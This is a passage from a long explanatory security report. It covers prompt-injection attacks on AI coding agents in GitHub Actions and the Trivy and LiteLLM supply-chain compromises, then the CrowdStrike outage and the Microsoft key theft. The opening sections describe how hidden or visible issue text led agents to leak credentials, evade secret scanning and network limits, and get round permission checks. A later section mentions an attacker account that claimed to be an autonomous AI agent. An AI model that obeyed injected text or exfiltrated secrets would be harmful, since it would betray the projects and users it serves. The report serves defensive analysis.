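| Text used in the attack | Pull request title | Issue title and comments | Hidden text in an issue |
| What it could do | Run commands and post comments | Run commands and post comments | Run commands and submit code |
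| What it exposed | Anthropic and GitHub keys | Google's Gemini key | Four credentials, including GitHub keys |
| Vendor's response | Rated the flaw critical, blocked one command and updated its documentation | Added protective instructions to the prompt | Called it a known limitation of the design and said it was exploring further restrictions |
| Reward | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |

The first two agents could start automatically when an outsider posted something. Copilot started only after a person assigned it the issue, but the attacker's instructions were in the issue's text, inside a kind of comment that GitHub does not display. The person therefore saw a harmless request, while Copilot also received the instructions.

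Copilot had the most protection. GitHub removed sensitive values from the commands the agent ran, scanned the agent's code for secrets before accepting it, and restricted its network connections. Guan got past all three. The network restriction had to allow connections to GitHub, where the agent submits its work, so the stolen credentials could be sent out the same way.

The Claude tool is the clearest example of a defence that adds risk, because its purpose is to find security flaws. The stolen credentials appeared in its report as a security finding. Anthropic told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", but a customer who installed it to examine code from strangers could easily have assumed that it was.

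These were demonstrations by researchers, and not every project that used the tools was vulnerable. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs triggered by pull requests from outside copies of a project, although some projects override this. However, The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE number. Customers with older versions may therefore not have known they needed to update.

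### Outside text, secrets and the power to act

All of these agents read text from outsiders, had access to valuable secrets and had tools that could expose those secrets. Together, these three things let a stranger use the agent's privileges. Each can be necessary for the agent's work. A triage agent, for example, has to read issues from strangers and report its conclusions somehow.

In Cline's case, the publishing keys were in a different job, so an organisation has to check which files the agent can change and which other programs trust them, as well as which secrets the agent holds. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), which examined 1,033 AI-assisted tools for GitHub Actions, describes a similar indirect route. An agent with no dangerous tools can still cause harm if a later program runs its output as a command.

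### Attacks and fixes since April

In June, Microsoft (2026) reported that Anthropic's agent for GitHub Actions could expose a job's secrets when it read untrusted text. RyotaK, a researcher at the Japanese security firm GMO Flatt Security, found another way to take over the same agent. By default, only people with permission to change a project's code can start the agent, but RyotaK got past this check using an automated account.

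RyotaK also found that Anthropic's example triage job turned the check off, although its documentation warned against doing so. Many projects copied the example, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*. Anthropic used the agent on the project containing the agent's own code, so an attacker could have reached every project that depended on it.

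Anthropic has fixed the flaw, and The Hacker News (2026) advises users to install version 1.0.94 or later. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* reports that, according to Anthropic, attackers had exploited some variants before the disclosure.

In July, Noma Security disclosed a case involving GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a service for running AI agents. Levi explains in *GitLost* that an outsider could obtain data from an organisation's private projects by posting an issue on a public one. Cross (2026) adds in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* that the agents had permission to read projects across the whole organisation and could post what they found as public comments. Cross knew of no confirmed attack outside the research.

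More recent data suggest that such attacks are rare but well aimed. Nakibly and Babo (*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, 2026) searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026 for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million. Of these, 17 targeted triage agents and 19 tried to steal secrets. Nineteen of the 43 were on projects owned by major AI and cloud companies. Nine named the target agent's actual tools or output fields, so those attackers had probably studied how the project used the agent.

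In July, someone hid a comment in an ordinary-looking bug report for Google's Gemini tool. The comment was addressed to the project's duplicate-finding agent and was meant to make it reveal a GitHub key.

The count is probably too low, because the study looked only for hidden text. It would have missed attacks like Khan's on Cline, which used a visible issue title. The researchers also replayed the 43 attacks, outside their original settings, against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, but the replays do not show how many succeeded on GitHub.

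Attackers can also exploit automated jobs that involve no AI. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes at least 83 malicious posts to 61 projects, most made within 43 minutes on 1 September. The posts could work only where a job inserted outside text directly into a command, and researchers found evidence of this in two cases. Developers can prevent that older mistake by keeping text and commands separate, but they have no equally reliable fix for an AI agent.

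### What each remedy stops and what it costs

Isbarov and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on remedies. They ran real GitHub jobs in temporary projects. For each defence, they counted how many of nine attacks still worked and how many of five ordinary review tasks the agent could still do.

Some of the attacks placed instructions in the text of a pull request. Others included an instruction file in the proposed changes. Coding agents normally treat such files as guidance from the project's owner, so an agent that loads the changes can give a stranger's instructions more weight than other outside text.

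| Defence | Attacks that still worked, out of 9 | Ordinary tasks completed, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Do not leave the GitHub key in the job's files | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove instruction files from the proposed changes | 3 | 4 |
| All three of these | 2 | 4 |
| Accept only trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| All four of these | 0 | 3 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge code | 9 | 4 |

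These figures are only a rough guide to usefulness because they come from just five ordinary tasks. The researchers also changed the settings for Google's agent so that outside pull requests could access secrets, which many projects would not allow.

**Removing secrets.** Keeping the GitHub key out of the job's files takes one line of configuration, and it stopped three attacks without making any tasks fail. But an agent also needs a key to use its model, and one attack stole that key. A separate program could hold the key and forward requests to the model, but someone would have to build and maintain it.

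Cline's agent had no publishing keys to remove. After the incident, Cline stopped using caches in release jobs, which makes those jobs slower. It also replaced its permanent npm keys with credentials tied to specific jobs. An attacker who controlled a release job might still misuse its credentials, but Cline would no longer have a forgotten key that still worked a week later.

An agent should have only the tools and permissions its task requires, a principle called **least privilege**. Restricting tools stopped the attacks that used commands to steal credentials, but it also prevented one ordinary task that needed commands. A list of permitted tools is safer than a list of banned ones. For example, Anthropic's fix for the flaw Guan reported blocked a single command, and he pointed out that an attacker could get the same information another way.

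Tool restrictions do not protect the agent's judgement. In one test, Claude missed a planted flaw after reading an added instruction file that placed certain security checks outside its responsibility. It had reported the same flaw when the file was absent. An organisation that relied on this review would have kept its keys safe but accepted vulnerable code.

Developers can separate reading from acting. One agent reads the outside text and chooses from a few permitted answers, such as "duplicate" or "needs a person", and a separate program with more privileges acts on the answer. An injection can still cause a wrong answer, but it cannot run arbitrary commands as long as the second program rejects any answer that isn't permitted.

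The closest test to full separation in *GitInject* let the agent advise but not merge code. This prevented automatic merging, but all nine attacks still achieved their original aims, such as stealing a key or corrupting a review. Removing one power is therefore a much weaker defense than full separation. But full separation would make the agent less useful, because it could not run a program to check whether a reported bug was real.

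A maintainer can approve each job before the agent starts. This stops an attack if the maintainer recognises it, but if they approve a malicious request, the agent is as exposed as it would be without the approval step. Requiring approval also delays every request.

The Copilot attack shows how approval can fail when a person and an agent see different text. Removing hidden comments before the agent reads an issue would help, and doing so stopped every attack in Nakibly and Babo's replay. But two-thirds of the hidden messages they identified came from projects coordinating their own agents, and those projects would need another way to coordinate them.

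Approval also has to cover every route to the final action. Cline told Khan that its main releases required a maintainer's approval, but the intruder could publish directly to npm with the stolen key.

**Trusting only known authors** stopped all nine test attacks, because they all came from outsiders. The loss of one task in five would probably be larger for an open-source project, whose triage agent exists largely to deal with reports from strangers.

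Better models may reduce the need for some of these measures. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted every attack in Isbarov and colleagues' comparison of nine models, though both instruction-file attacks still worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But five failed attempts are weak evidence of safety, because the researchers calculate that an attack that fails five times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 43%.

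Whether an attack works also depends on its wording and setting. On GitHub, three Claude models in the study resisted four attacks in issue or pull request text, whereas Opus 4.5 had obeyed Khan's issue title every time. On Hugging Face, Claude Code followed a pull request's instruction to reveal a key in all five runs, though the same instruction had failed on GitHub. A buyer therefore needs to test the whole system. When the researchers compared three simulators with real GitHub jobs, the best one missed 10 of 14 working attacks and the other two missed all 14. This was mainly because the simulators did not reproduce where the real jobs stored credentials.

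Cline removed its triage agents and says any future automation will be read-only and unable to run commands. A read-only agent could still suggest labels and point out likely duplicates, which may be most of what a maintainer needs.

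## The 2026 compromise of the Trivy vulnerability scanner

Trivy is an open-source scanner that compares software components with lists of known vulnerabilities. In March 2026, attackers altered it so that it stole passwords and keys from the organisations running it. The attack worked because many organisations trusted the scanner and ran it next to their most valuable credentials. An AI scanner in the same position would carry the same risk. It would also be exposed to prompt injection, such as instructions hidden in a bug report, which would not work on a conventional program like Trivy.

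### Why scanners run close to credentials

Many software developers use an automated build system, which turns source code into a finished program, then tests, scans and publishes it. Publishing requires credentials, such as the key to a package registry or a cloud account. Build systems often keep these in environment variables, which are settings that any program in the same job can read. A scanner in that job can therefore read the credentials, although it needs few or none of them to do its work.

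An attacker who alters a popular scanner can collect credentials from its users without breaking into each organisation separately. According to BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026), more than 10,000 automated jobs on GitHub refer to the Trivy action, which runs Trivy in GitHub Actions. In ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* (2026), Kiran Raj of the security firm Endor Labs argues that the attackers chose security tools deliberately, because such tools run where valuable secrets are likely to be.

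### The February breach and the AI agent

The attackers first got in through an automated job that Trivy's project ran on proposed changes. Anyone could propose a change, and the job would run their code with access to the project's secrets. BoostSecurity's software had flagged this weakness in November 2025, but the company does not mention warning Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy.

On 27 February, someone used the weakness to copy secrets from the memory of the machine running the job. The secrets probably included a token for aqua-bot, an automated account that could change several of Aqua's projects. The intruder then made the Trivy project private, deleted most of its past releases and uploaded a suspicious version of its code editor extension (StepSecurity, 2026).

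StepSecurity attributes the token theft to hackerbot-claw, a GitHub account that attacked several open-source projects that week. The account called itself an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5" (Robert, 2026, *Trivy GitHub repository wiped by AI bot*). If StepSecurity is right, an AI agent carried out the breach that made the March attack possible.

The timing makes it doubtful that the hackerbot-claw account was used for the theft. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* (2026) traces the theft to a throwaway account that acted about five hours before hackerbot-claw's campaign began. That account used a script based on a publicly available method and had tried a similar attack on another project a month earlier. But a Trivy maintainer who examined the audit logs believes the same attacker was probably behind both accounts.

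One attacker most likely stole the token with an ordinary script and then used an AI agent in the wider campaign. The agent may well have had the token by 28 February, when aqua-bot created branches with the same unusual emoji name that hackerbot-claw used in its proposals. But nobody has shown that AI carried out the original theft, or how much a person directed the agent afterwards. Cohen (2026) describes the hackerbot-claw account as "autonomous or semi-autonomous", while Datadog, another target, writes only that the attacker claimed to be an AI agent.

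The attack also targeted AI assistants. The altered editor extension contained prompts meant for AI agents on developers' machines and remained available for about 34 hours, according to Robert.

### Why replacing the credentials failed

Aqua disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones still worked. BoostSecurity thinks Aqua probably never replaced the aqua-bot token.

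Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) gives another possible explanation. Aqua replaced its credentials over a few days instead of revoking them all at once. An intruder with one working token could have used it to read the new secrets as Aqua created them, and so kept access even after Aqua had replaced every credential.

It is safer to revoke all the old credentials before creating replacements, although automated jobs will fail in the meantime. An organisation also has to check that the old credentials no longer work, as the Cline incident showed. Aqua's mistake left the attacker with access for about 20 days.

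### From Trivy to Checkmarx

At 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attacker used aqua-bot to change 76 of the Trivy action's 77 version tags. A version tag is a label for a particular state of the code, and anyone with enough permission can move it to different code. Jobs that requested one of the changed tags now received the attacker's version of the action. The attacker also changed all seven tags of setup-trivy, a related component, and released a malicious version of Trivy itself, 0.69.4.

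Users had little reason to notice the compromise, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), because the altered action ran the malware first and then the real scan, so the job finished normally and produced a genuine report. By then, the malware had searched the machine's memory and files for secrets, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that differed from Aqua's by two swapped letters.

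Other organisations' automation spread the malicious release further. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Mac and Linux computers, picked up version 0.69.4, ran basic tests on six platforms and distributed it without human review.

Aqua removed the malicious files, but on 22 March the attackers published two more altered versions on Docker Hub, a store of packaged software. A day later, they reached the security company Checkmarx. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that they used a compromised service account to change all 35 version tags of the GitHub action for KICS, Checkmarx's scanner for cloud configuration files. SOCRadar (2026) reports that they also affected Checkmarx's code editor extensions.

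The malware carried the label "TeamPCP Cloud stealer", after a known criminal group. Aqua considers the group's involvement plausible but warns that the label could be a false flag. In July, the FBI published an alert about the group's methods, according to Critical Start's *TeamPCP Software Supply Chain Campaigns* (2026).

### How a security scan exposed LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a gateway that many AI applications use to reach models. It accepts requests in one format and forwards them to whichever company's model the developer has chosen. A single installation can therefore hold keys for many model providers, which makes it another attractive target.

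The company behind LiteLLM scanned its software with Trivy before publishing it. Its chief executive and chief technology officer blame three weaknesses in that process (Dholakia and Jaff, *Security Townhall Updates*, 2026). The build did not specify a version of Trivy, so it could pick up the malicious one. Every step ran in a shared environment on CircleCI, an automated build service, which contained long-lived publishing keys.

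Because LiteLLM used CircleCI, the attackers probably did not get in through the altered tags on GitHub. Dholakia and Jaff believe a compromised Trivy package ran during the scan and read the publishing keys. Pinning Trivy to a set version would have kept that package out. Running the scan separately, without access to the keys, would have prevented the theft even if the package ran.

On 24 March, the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. They uploaded both versions directly, bypassing the checks in LiteLLM's build process. One version ran its malware whenever Python started, even if the user's program never called LiteLLM.

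Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch discovered the attack while testing a plugin for Cursor, an AI code editor. *Anatomy of a supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the plugin installed LiteLLM automatically. McMahon had knowingly accepted only the plugin, but his computer's security also depended on LiteLLM, the scanner LiteLLM used and an automated account at Aqua.

### How long the attacks lasted and how many organisations they reached

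The table shows how long the malicious files were available. The Trivy figures come from Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), and the LiteLLM figures come from LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The last row is for a separate attack in October.

| Malicious software | Date in 2026 | Time available |
|---|---|---|
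| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March | About 3 hours |
| Altered setup-trivy tags | 19 March | About 4 hours |
| Altered Trivy action tags | 19–20 March | About 12 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 on Docker Hub | 22–23 March | About 10 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March | About 40 minutes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI | 21 October | Less than 2 hours |

Aqua identified the 19 March attack in about three hours, but the altered action tags stayed in place until the next morning. The attacker had also made it harder for users to warn one another. Aqua-bot deleted the online discussion of the February breach, and 47 accounts flooded its replacement with generic praise within 12 seconds, according to BoostSecurity.

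The quick discovery at LiteLLM was partly luck. McMahon investigated because his computer ran out of memory and stopped responding, and malware that used less memory might have gone unnoticed for much longer. His team used Claude Code, an AI tool, to help find the cause.

No reliable count of victims exists. Hartman and Johnson (2026), in *When the Security Scanner Became the Weapon*, write that thousands of build pipelines ran the altered scanner on 19 March. BoostSecurity's figure of 10,000 includes every job that refers to the action, even those that did not run that night. Rankiteo's *Trivy supply chain breach compromises over 1,000 SaaS environments* (2026), which repeats reporting by CSO Online, counts affected online business services instead.

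The best evidence of scale is a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack on LiteLLM. According to Help Net Security, the security firm Hudson Rock examined the archive in August and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Cisco. The links do not show how much data the attackers took from each company or whether they used it.

Another firm, CloudSEK, estimated that the LiteLLM attack exposed about 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines. Codekeeper's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposed 2,500+ Organizations* (2026) notes that CloudSEK describes these figures as reconstructed exposure and does not claim that attackers broke into every organisation.

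In at least one case, according to Cantina's *TeamPCP Trivy supply chain attack*, attackers used a key exposed by the scanner to gain access to a European Commission cloud account. The key would also have let them move into the Commission's other accounts, but there was no evidence at the time of the analysis that they had done so.

### Fixed versions

Aqua advises users to pin the Trivy action to a full commit hash, which identifies one exact version of the code, rather than to a version tag, which can be moved to different code. The hash is computed from the version's contents and history. If an attacker changed the contents, the new version would have a different hash, and a job pinned to the old hash would continue to use the original code.

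Customers running LiteLLM's official Docker image did not receive the malicious release in March because the image pinned its packages to specific versions.

Pinning code to a hash guarantees only that the code stays the same, not that it is safe. When preparing the malicious Trivy release, the attacker pinned one of its components to a harmful commit, a change that looked like good security practice. Pinning can also cause ordinary failures. When Trivy's maintainers deleted old versions of setup-trivy during the clean-up, jobs that relied on those versions stopped working.

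### Short-lived credentials and signed releases

PyPI's trusted publishing service gives a build job a temporary credential once the job proves its identity, so developers do not have to store a permanent key that a compromised scanner could steal. Trusted publishing would have made the March attack on LiteLLM considerably harder, because the attackers used a stored key to publish from outside the build system.

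A publisher can also sign each release with a private key, so that users can verify the signature to confirm who produced the software. LiteLLM adopted both measures after March. It also tied permission to publish to one account on a particular office laptop, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the company's investigation into the October attack. In May, someone published a configuration file containing the master key to one of LiteLLM's internal systems. The team noticed and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, an attacker used it to obtain a token with full control of LiteLLM's code on GitHub, and later obtained tokens belonging to two engineers.

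Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule to deliver bug fixes to customers every day. The change let any two engineers make a release, with one starting it and the other approving it. The attacker used one stolen token to start the malicious release and another to approve it.

LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline then "built, signed and published" the malware. Users who checked the signature would have found it valid. The security firm Wiz put downloads at about 49,000, though one user or automated system can account for several. Signatures and temporary credentials are still worthwhile because they force an attacker to take over the release process itself, but they give little protection once that has happened.

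### Waiting for updates or installing them quickly

After the March attack, LiteLLM told users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it could confirm that a later release was safe. It later found a flaw in how versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 check users' keys. A user who followed the March advice and then forgot to update would have avoided the malware but might still have been running vulnerable software months later.

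One option is to update regularly but wait briefly before installing each release. LiteLLM plans such a delay for its own build tools, and Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* argues that installing every release immediately amounts to "automating your own breach". According to the times in the table, a 24-hour delay would have avoided every malicious release listed there, but it would not have been enough to avoid the altered editor extension in February.

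Aqua's experience also supports waiting. Its commercial product uses a separate copy of Trivy that lags behind the open-source version and goes through a security review before each update. The malicious code never entered that copy.

Delaying an update helps only if someone examines or runs the new release during the waiting period. Otherwise, the malware goes undiscovered for longer. Even a day can be too long when attackers already know about the flaw that the update fixes, as they did in October's PHP emergency.

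Organisations therefore need a faster route for urgent security fixes, but attackers could try to exploit it by disguising malware as an emergency patch. LiteLLM has announced that it will distribute the most serious fixes through a private registry before publishing them. Organisations with access to the registry will have time to update before attackers can study the patch, while everyone else will remain vulnerable without knowing it.

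Isolating the scanner makes the choice easier. If it runs in a separate job that has no publishing keys and can connect only to the addresses it needs, a malicious update has much less to steal and fewer ways to send it out. The organisation can then update sooner with less risk. It still has to trust the scan results, since an altered scanner could report that vulnerable software is safe.

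## Dominant security and cloud vendors: the CrowdStrike outage and the Microsoft key theft

Users of the Trivy scanner could have avoided most of its altered versions by waiting a day before updating. Customers of CrowdStrike, one of the largest security companies, could not delay the new detection rules it sent on 19 July 2024, which accidentally crashed millions of their computers. A year earlier, spies had used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of government departments and other organisations. Both failures were at the vendor, and customers could have done little to prevent them.

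### The faulty CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each computer to look for attacks. The sensor contains AI models, but the crash came from a fault in a separate set of rules written by CrowdStrike's engineers, which the company can change without releasing a new version of the sensor.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a new type of rule, added in February 2024 to catch attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange messages. Each rule could check 21 values, but the sensor supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because every rule accepted anything for the 21st value, so the sensor never read it. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a specific 21st value. The sensor then read memory past the end of its 20-item list and crashed.

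The analysis has six findings:

- When CrowdStrike built the sensor, it did not check that the number of values a rule expected matched the number supplied.
- The sensor did not check the length of the list before reading from it.
- The tests used only rules that accepted any value in the last position.
- The program that checks new rules wrongly assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.
- CrowdStrike did not test each new rule in the part of the sensor that would run it.
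- It did not release new rules in stages, starting with a small group of computers.

The first five findings concern one bug, and any large program has others. The sixth, that CrowdStrike did not release the update in stages, explains the scale of the outage. If the company had started with 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed and stopped when they failed, only about 85,000 would have crashed. It now releases rules in stages and lets customers choose when to receive them, but customers who receive them later also wait longer for protection against new attacks.

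CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that the company and an outside reviewer both concluded that attackers could not have exploited the bug.

### Why one bad rule stopped the whole computer

When an ordinary program crashes, Windows closes it and keeps running. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and every other program. If code in the kernel makes an invalid memory access, Windows shuts down the whole machine because the system's state may be corrupted.

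Security companies accept this risk for good reasons. From the kernel, Falcon can monitor every program that starts and every file that changes, and can block malware before it reaches the disk. It also loads early when the computer starts, so that malware cannot load first.

Recovery was much harder because Falcon loads early in a computer's startup. CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes, but many affected computers crashed again at each restart, before they could download the correction. Staff had to repair many of them by hand. By 29 July, the number of Falcon's Windows sensors online was about 99% of the number in the week before the update, a difference within the normal weekly variation of about 1%.

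CrowdStrike says that the update contained only configuration data, though news reports often call it a new kernel driver (a program that runs in the kernel). The difference matters because new versions of the sensor go through Microsoft's certification tests with the configuration data current at the time. Data that arrives later can change how the certified sensor behaves without another round of tests.

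Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines, hospitals and banks were among the victims because CrowdStrike sells mainly to large organisations. A vendor's share of all computers can therefore greatly understate how much depends on the vendor.

There is no authoritative figure for the total loss. A few days after the outage, Parametrix, which sells insurance against cloud outages, estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, had lost $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that. The estimate came from a model and leaves out smaller companies and most of the world. Vumetric's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages* (2024) reports that Delta Air Lines put its own losses at about $500 million. Delta was then preparing to seek damages from CrowdStrike and Microsoft, so it had a reason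 to estimate high.

### Security products begin to leave the kernel

Microsoft started developing an alternative to kernel access two months after the outage, according to *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026). The result, the Windows endpoint security platform, became generally available on 17 November 2026. It lets security products run as ordinary programs. Windows sends them data on activity involving files, running programs and system settings, and blocks anything they identify as malicious. Microsoft's *What's next* says Windows can also recover if one of these products or its rules causes a problem during start-up.

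Eight vendors plan to use the platform. Bitdefender and Sophos expect to release products in late 2026, CrowdStrike in early 2027 and the rest by the middle of that year, although Microsoft's own Defender will be a preview at first.

The move is partial. A CrowdStrike executive quoted by Microsoft describes the platform as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" in Falcon, so Falcon will presumably keep some code in the kernel, where a mistake could still crash the computer. ilSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* points out that a security program outside the kernel can still freeze, slow the machine down or apply a wrong rule. If the rule blocked a hospital's patient records software on every computer, doctors couldn't use it even though Windows was still running.

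The platform also adds a shared component to eight competing products. A fault in Microsoft's code could affect all of them at once, though Microsoft may well test that code more thoroughly than each vendor would test its own.

### How one signing key opened many mailboxes

When someone logs in to Microsoft's mail service, Microsoft issues a token, a digital pass that identifies them to the mail server. Microsoft signs the token with a secret key, and the server checks the signature, so the user doesn't have to enter the password again. Anyone who steals the key can make a valid token in another person's name.

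In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 did this with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) links the group to the Chinese government. (The Board was a US panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major incidents.)

The stolen key was for personal accounts and should not have given access to business or government mail. But customers had asked for a single place to look up Microsoft's valid keys, so Microsoft listed the personal and business keys together. It did not adequately update the software that checked tokens, so some services, including mail, accepted tokens signed with either kind of key. Anyone holding the stolen key could therefore open almost any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service.

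The group used the stolen key against 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These numbers are far smaller than the 8.5 million computers affected by the CrowdStrike outage, but they reflect the spies' choice of targets. Unlike an accident, which affects everyone it can reach, an intruder who wants to stay hidden has good reason to use only a fraction of the access available.

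The key theft was also harder to notice than the outage, which visibly crashed computers. The State Department noticed the theft about a month after it began, through an alert that its own staff had written. Many other customers could not have written such an alert because it relied on a detailed log of mailbox access that Microsoft provided only with a more expensive licence. Even after the discovery, only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, and some of them mistook its warnings for spam.

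### What the Board concluded

The Board found that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". In one of its examples, Microsoft avoided a repeat of an outage but gave attackers more time to use a stolen key. Microsoft used to replace the signing keys for personal accounts by hand. After this process contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing the keys altogether. It had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but the key still worked two years later.

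Other cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google keeps a record of many of the tokens it issues, which helps it recognise forged ones, and Amazon and Oracle use separate keys for different users or customers. If Microsoft had used a separate key for each customer, a thief would have needed 22 keys to reach the same 22 organisations.

Nobody outside the group is known to have found out how it obtained the key. Microsoft investigated 46 theories. In September 2023, it published the most likely one, that the key had leaked in a file saved after a system crash. It soon realised it had no evidence of such a file, but did not correct the public account until March 2024. The Board objected strongly to the delay because customers who believed Microsoft had found the leak would also have believed the leak was closed.

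By November 2024, Microsoft had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to its most urgent security problems (Microsoft, 2024). Judging whether that effort worked would require a record of incidents.

### Compromises at vendors in 2025 and 2026

In November 2026, Microsoft told customers that an attacker had exploited a flaw in Entra Connect Health, a service that monitors log-in systems. Cimpanu reports that the attacker collected administrators' email addresses and general settings from customers' accounts. Microsoft had introduced the flaw in a July update and fixed it about four months later. The loss was far less serious than the 2023 key theft, but it also began with one mistake in a service that many customers share.

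Security companies have also had breaches. In autumn 2025, the firewall maker SonicWall said that an intruder had obtained files from its cloud backup service. The company first said that the breach affected under 5% of customers, then said that it affected every customer that used the service.

In November 2026, an intruder spent nearly two days inside the cloud accounts of Barracuda, which sells email protection and security monitoring. According to the company's account in *Forty-four hours* (Kjoelen, 2026), Barracuda had given an outside AI company an access key for a project and forgotten to cancel it when the work ended. Someone broke into the AI company in October and apparently found the key there. On 1 November, they used it to enter Barracuda's systems, where they collected more passwords and keys and reached about 10 cloud accounts. Barracuda has contacted the customers it thinks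 could be affected.

Traces of the intrusion match ARTEX, an open-source set of AI agents for authorised security testing that criminals and state-backed groups also use. Kjoelen notes that people usually step in to direct the agents at important moments, so the match does not mean that AI acted alone.

Barracuda had warned about this kind of risk nine months earlier, saying that suppliers' accounts often stay active after a contract ends and describing a ransomware attack that began with such an account. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding the same gaps in security programs* (2026) reports that 66% of the incidents in Barracuda's 2025 data involved a supplier or other third party, up from 45% in 2024. The figures come from Barracuda's own monitoring service and include suppliers of every size, so they do not show that large vendors in particular have become more dangerous.

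Cloud customers can also lose service without losing data. Gulf News' *AI accelerates threat discovery, but are businesses keeping pace with resilience demands?* describes an October 2026 power problem at a London site that disrupted Google Cloud and, through it, services at Revolut, Lloyds and HSBC. It also mentions a ransomware attack on the Japanese provider IDCF Cloud that may have affected hundreds of organisations.

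### The monoculture argument

Farmers who all plant the same variety of a crop can lose everything to one disease. In 2003, Dan Geer and six other security experts applied this idea to computers in *CyberInsecurity*. Nearly everyone used Windows, so an attack that worked on one machine would work on nearly all of them. Attackers would also concentrate on Windows, because each flaw they found there gave them more victims. The authors suggested that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry. (A trade group that included Microsoft's competitors published the report.)

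The cloud market is less concentrated than the operating system market was then, but Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google still received about 63% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in mid-2025.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, shows that a monoculture can do harm even if nothing breaks. In the paper's model, two firms hire from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself, with errors unrelated to the other firm's, or buy a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. If both buy it, they get the same ranking with the same errors, so the firm that chooses second has no independent assessment of the remaining applicants. Under some conditions, the two firms together hire worse people than if neither had used the algorithm, even though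 each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does.

Firms choosing security products face a similar incentive, although this result does not carry over directly because they are not competing for the same applicants. A company that chooses the best-known security product gets the full benefit of its quality, while most of the extra risk its choice creates falls on others.

The main argument for relying on large vendors is that they defend their customers better than most customers could defend themselves. A small law firm cannot build a system like Google's for checking tokens or watch its mail server all night. Central control can also make repairs faster. When Microsoft cancelled the stolen key, it protected every customer at once, whereas each website owner had to install October's PHP patch separately.

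This argument is strong for small organisations but weaker for those with their own good security teams, such as the State Department, which caught an intrusion that Microsoft had missed.

Buying from several vendors may also provide less independence than it seems to. Help Net Security's *Why a decade-old EnCase driver still works as an EDR killer* (2026) describes malware that can abuse one outdated Windows driver to shut down 59 widely used security products. A company running two of those products could lose both to the same attack.

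### One failure a year in two different patterns

Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious security failure in any year. On average, one firm fails each year, whether or not the firms share a vendor. The table compares three arrangements. In the first, the firms fail independently. In the second, four vendors serve 25 firms each, and the vendors fail independently. In the third, all 100 firms depend on one vendor. In the second and third arrangements, all of a vendor's customers fail when the vendor does.

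| | Independent firms | Four vendors | One vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures per year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 37% | 96% | 99% |
| Chance that at least 20 firms fail in the same year | About 1 in 40 billion billion | 3.9% | 1% |
| Chance that at least 50 firms fail in the same year | Practically zero | 0.06% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail in the same year | Practically zero | 1 in 100 million | 1% |

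If all 100 firms use one vendor, they all go down together once a century on average. A manager would learn almost nothing about that risk from ten years without a failure, because the vendor has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one.

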